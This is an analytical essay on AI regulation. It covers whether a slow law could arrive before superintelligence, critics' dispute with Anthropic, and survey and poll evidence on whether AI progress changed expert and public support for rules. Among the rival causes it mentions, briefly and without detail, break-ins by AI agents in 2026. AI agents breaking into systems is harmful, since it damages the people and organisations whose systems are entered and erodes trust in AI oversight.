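Even on very short timelines, a slow law has a good chance of arriving in time. Suppose that Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year also applies to the year after, and that the SAFE AI Act becomes law in June 2027. Its main provisions would take effect in December 2028, two years after its sponsors published the draft. The chance that superintelligence arrives before then is

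1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

The law would be in time in the other 44% of cases. That chance is too high to ignore, but low enough that an advocate who accepts Christiano's forecast should care more about emergency powers than about the rest of the bill.

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) draws a third conclusion, that government itself needs a quicker way to act.

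### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026 a group of critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests.

The signatories agree on little else. Nate Soares wants AI development halted worldwide, while the pseudonymous writer Beff Jezos founded a movement to speed it up. Steven Pinker doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. The philosopher Émile Torres fiercely criticizes the movement Soares belongs to. Their statement shows that distrust of Anthropic has spread among people with very different views, but it doesn't show what any of them would want instead.

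Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and signed the statement, told Hashim and colleagues that "numerous AI safety groups" agreed in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. Outsiders can't check how many groups there were, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. But the motive he describes is plausible. Anthropic's stock market launch gave hundreds of employees more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh, and many of the company's early staff have ties to the AI safety movement. If 200 of those employees gave away 5% of that money, safety groups and other charities would receive at least $1 billion.

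Anthropic had defended its record the month before. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 1047, listed reasons for doubt, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered these doubts by citing costly decisions the company had made. They included supporting SB 53, strictly filtering biological questions, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

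Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill. He said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and promised to revise the wording so that states kept more power. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard was not very strong.

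Advocates had argued for years about whether safety-minded companies should build advanced AI. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a 2025 debate on the question. The commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere, but said that when a safety-minded company builds AI, it makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he too would have preferred that nobody work towards superintelligence.

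A simple calculation shows what they would need to agree on. Let L be the chance that a careful company leads the race if it takes part, g the amount by which a careful leader lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with a careless one, and a the risk that the company adds by making everyone hurry. Taking part reduces the total risk only if

L × g > a

If the careful company has a 30% chance of leading, and its leadership would cut the risk from 30% to 20%, its expected benefit is a reduction of three percentage points. The company does more harm than good if its presence adds more risk than that. Anthropic's defenders can point to its influence on rivals, such as OpenAI's promise to match its embedded evaluators, while critics can cite METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Neither side has a way to measure how much risk the company's presence adds.

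Jack Clark gave the usual answer about competitive pressure in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but did not say what it had slowed or for how long. Sun reported in the *New York Times* that a few Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on. She wrote that Amodei rejected the suggestion and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

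## Whether faster AI progress explains the change

Many experts who now want stricter rules say rapid progress in AI persuaded them. But AI improved throughout the period, so any change of opinion since 2015 came after some advance. The explanation is worth testing only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

If AI progress is the main cause, opinion should shift soon after large gains in capability, shift most among the people who see those gains up close, and not reverse while capabilities are still rising. These predictions match beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive fairly well, but they match what people ask governments to do much less well.

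### Opinion after capability gains

Experts have often shortened their AI timelines around the time of major advances, as we would expect if faster progress were changing their views. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton and Bengio shortened their own estimates in the same months.

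Support for safeguards has not risen in step with AI progress. Most of the increase in the share of researchers who wanted more safety research had probably happened by 2019, and the share grew by only two percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025, when the models were far better, he called approval before release "disastrous".

Experts associate faster AI progress with greater danger. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr. When the institute told experts to assume rapid progress up to 2030, the median was 10%. The gap was proportionally larger for a catastrophe by 2030, for which the institute reports medians of 0.08% with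 slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

The panelists' written reasons show how people can see AI as dangerous without concluding that it calls for a new law. Some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything so deadly happened. Others thought governments would be slow to restrict releases because companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action. Someone who believes that could become much more worried about AI and still see little need for a new law.

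### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of views on regulation is a survey of people who are not AI experts. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, then asked a second sample of 504 the same questions in spring 2023.

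| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points has a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of parties can't explain the rise either. Republicans were less supportive of regulation in both years, and their share of the sample grew from 55% to 59%, which by itself would have lowered overall support by about half a point. But different people answered in each year, and the officials who chose to answer in 2023 may have differed in other ways from those who answered a year earlier.

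Hatz and colleagues found no significant change, however, in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, democracy or daily life between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for any specific policy. If officials had learned something new about the technology from ChatGPT, their expectations should have changed too. They may instead have heard more people calling for regulation and accepted the general idea.

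The stable answers on policy may also reflect the small number of responses to each question. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so about 170 people per wave answered each question, and the survey could easily have missed a rise of less than ten points. On a broader question, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, but the researchers also used that question in an experiment, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

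The biggest difficulty is how much happened between the two waves. By the time the second group answered, in May and June 2023, officials had seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and Altman's Senate testimony. Any combination of these could have caused the 18-point increase. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences, but still think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances. A third wave in late 2025, when models were much stronger and the US government had turned against regulation, would have been a good test of that forecast.

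### Whether close observers moved most

The divide between laboratory and academic researchers in Field's interviews is what the explanation predicts, but recruitment could have caused it too. A better test compares changes over time:

extra change = change among close observers − change among everyone else

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a rough version of this comparison. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's effect on society by 0.20 levels. Superforecasters, who are skilled in forecasting rather than AI, raised theirs by 0.39. The experts' extra change is therefore −0.19, but it should be positive if the explanation were right. The superforecasters had started lower, which left them more room to raise their forecasts, but they also expected faster progress on one technical measure. Their median forecast for when an AI model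 would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

The panel is weak evidence of what insiders think, because few of its experts work at leading AI companies. None of the repeated surveys covers staff at these companies as a separate group. The claim that these staff were the first to change their views in 2026 depends mostly on commentators and anonymous sources.

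Well-informed people can also see the same advance and continue to disagree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exchange in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, between 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the group sizes don't show how common each view was.

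Americans who use AI often are slightly less likely than the public as a whole to want more regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Among frequent users, 26% were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that faster AI progress changed experts' views, because people who dislike AI probably avoid it, and using a chatbot is very different from watching an unreleased model in tests.

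### The reaction of 2025 and early 2026

The explanation fits the period from 2025 to early 2026 least well. METR's time horizon more than tripled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. Over much of the same period, the White House was trying to remove rules on AI, and safety advocates were losing influence there.

The launch of GPT-5 made their position worse. OpenAI had promoted the model heavily, and it set records on benchmarks, but the launch had technical faults and many users thought the model was a step backwards. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

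Journalists' accounts of the advocates seem to conflict but could both be right, since people can grow more alarmed while fewer politicians listen to them. In the month of GPT-5's release, Wong (2025) described the advocates in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* as more panicked and harder to dismiss. Around the same time, Bloomberg Law published an essay titled *The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument*.

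For an article in MIT Technology Review that December, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. He found that they still generally favoured stronger regulation, although most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. The opening of the article also appears in his newsletter, Obsolete, as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

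Their reasons for not changing their views had little to do with the latest model. Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner thought that AGI would deserve a lot of work even if it might be 30 years away, and pointed out that most estimates had already shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved, saying "Thank God we have more time." Daniel Kokotajlo was more worried about government, and told Lovely that "AI policy seems to be getting worse".

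So the advocates had lost political influence, but their opinion of regulation had not changed. Lovely chose prominent figures in the movement, so he would have missed anyone who had quietly lost interest. The small rise in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly makes up for this, but it concerned how much the panelists expected AI to change society, not which laws they wanted.

Public demand does not explain the turn in Washington either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US chose between packages of rules. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulation, and they generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public oversight to company self-regulation. The loss of influence was also only partial, since California enacted SB 53 less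 than two months after GPT-5 came out.

The prediction of no reversal clearly fails for the companies. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that people respond to surprises, not to the level of capability:

surprise = progress observed − progress expected

GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours was well above that of any earlier model in METR's table. But someone who had expected it to manage six-hour tasks would have been disappointed, and could sensibly have lengthened their timeline. Disappointed expectations like this probably explain much of what Lovely's interviewees told him. However, this kind of explanation can be made to fit any result, because anyone can invent a suitable expectation afterwards.

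Forecasts written down in advance remove that risk. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. If models go well beyond that, the experts with the lowest forecasts will be the most surprised, and should change their views on danger, and perhaps on rules, more than their colleagues do. The institute could check this by asking the same people again.

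Belief in rapid progress may also work against safeguards. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI helped convince the US government that it had to control the technology. When Amodei resisted letting the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract. Marcus presents the hype as only one possible reason for Hegseth's behaviour, but his argument fits UCL's finding that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want it developed quickly.

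### Rival causes and their dates

At least five other causes could have changed expert opinion, but some came at the wrong time to explain particular changes. The table lists AI's growing role in AI research separately because experts mentioned it more than any other form of progress in 2026.

| Possible cause | Main dates | Changes it could explain | Changes it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | Shorter timelines and officials' support for regulation in 2023 | Researchers' earlier support for safety research |
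| AI doing AI research | June to November 2026 | Shorter timelines in late 2026; proposed limits on automated research | Demands for licences in 2023 |
| Break-ins by AI agents | From July 2026 | The October containment letter; OpenAI's call for national rules | Anthropic's requests in June 2026 |
| Commercial interest | Throughout | Companies' weaker requests in 2025 | Academics' support for strict laws |
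| Changes of government | January 2025, November 2026 | Which laws people think worth asking for | Changes in technical forecasts |
| Example of colleagues | May 2023, September 2026 | Clusters of public statements | Why the first people spoke |

Looking only at the autumn overstates the effect of the break-ins, because much of the support for rules already existed. Of the 42 cybersecurity specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology survey, which closed before the incidents, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a poll from May, 77% of American voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

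Those high starting figures also make the incidents' effect hard to measure. If 93% of a group already favour mandatory rules, a later survey can show a rise of at most seven points, however frightened people have become. A question about strictness, such as whether an official should be able to block a release, would leave more room for change. The incidents probably had more effect on how strict and urgent people's demands were than on whether they wanted rules at all.

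The events of September 2026 came too close together to be much help in separating the causes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, described its automated research intern on the 6th and announced its mathematical proof on the 8th. Coxon's resignation also came on the 8th, OpenAI called for national rules on the 9th, and Amodei published his plan for pacing on the 12th. Amodei gave both faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons, so his account doesn't separate the causes either.

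The cause of the November changes is clearer. Christiano and Kokotajlo both moved towards shorter timelines soon after METR's report on Anthropic, and more than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that signs of AI speeding up AI research can change an expert's forecast. It is weaker evidence that such signs change views on regulation, which both men had supported for years.

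Politics explains the timing of public demands better than the progress shown in METR's chart does. Companies asked for less after a president hostile to AI regulation took office, and advocates in Congress asked for more as Democratic control began to look possible. Both shifts could have happened without anyone changing their beliefs. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that its respondents agreed anonymously on mandatory regulation but that this had not led to broad public calls for it, as one would expect if people wait to make a demand until it looks safe or winnable.

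The influence of colleagues is harder to treat as a competing explanation. If new models alarm a few insiders and their statements then persuade others, progress is still the original cause, even for people who never saw the models. But a respected colleague can be persuasive and wrong, so each expert who voices concern after the first few adds less evidence about the danger than it appears to.

### What the public polls add

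American opinion seems to have moved in the same direction. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults taken between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In 2023, 49% had said it was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The change seems smaller than this 15-point difference, because 19% of the 2023 respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said AI was developing too fast rose from about 60% to 66%. The two surveys also had different samples and wording.

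Another pair of polls would suggest that support for slowing AI fell. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing. Hardly anybody thinks the public grew more relaxed about AI in those three years, so the wording of the question evidently affects the results more than any change in opinion does.

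Polls that repeat the same question are a safer way to measure change. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the true rise was probably between two and ten points. The share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose much more, from 7% to 21%. It was at 11% in August, so most of the growth came in the two months when a resignation, the companies' calls for restraint and an election campaign were all in the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

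The public's alarm about AI is also mixed with support for developing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted the US to develop it faster than China, even though slowing down was the more popular option overall.

If experts and the public changed their views together, the most likely common cause would be something both could see, such as the break-ins. Members of the public can't inspect unreleased models, and few follow METR's measurements, so a similar rise among them would mean that technical knowledge wasn't necessary for the change. But experts may still have changed their views for a different reason. They may have reacted to the evidence, and the public to the experts. The order of events in autumn 2026 fits this explanation fairly well. A rise among the public also wouldn't show that experts had changed their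 views, and no expert survey asked the same question about regulation in both December 2025 and October 2026.

One experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. In March 2024, ScienceBlog reports, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read that human-level AI might arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income among the 2,440 adults in the study. This suggests that believing AI is close is not enough to make people want government action.

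The policies in that experiment concerned jobs, not dangerous models, and reading one forecast is a much weaker experience than watching AI improve for a year. A version for AI researchers could show METR's latest findings to a random half of them, then ask all of them about licensing, audits and a pause. It would need a far larger sample than Field's experiment with warning passages.
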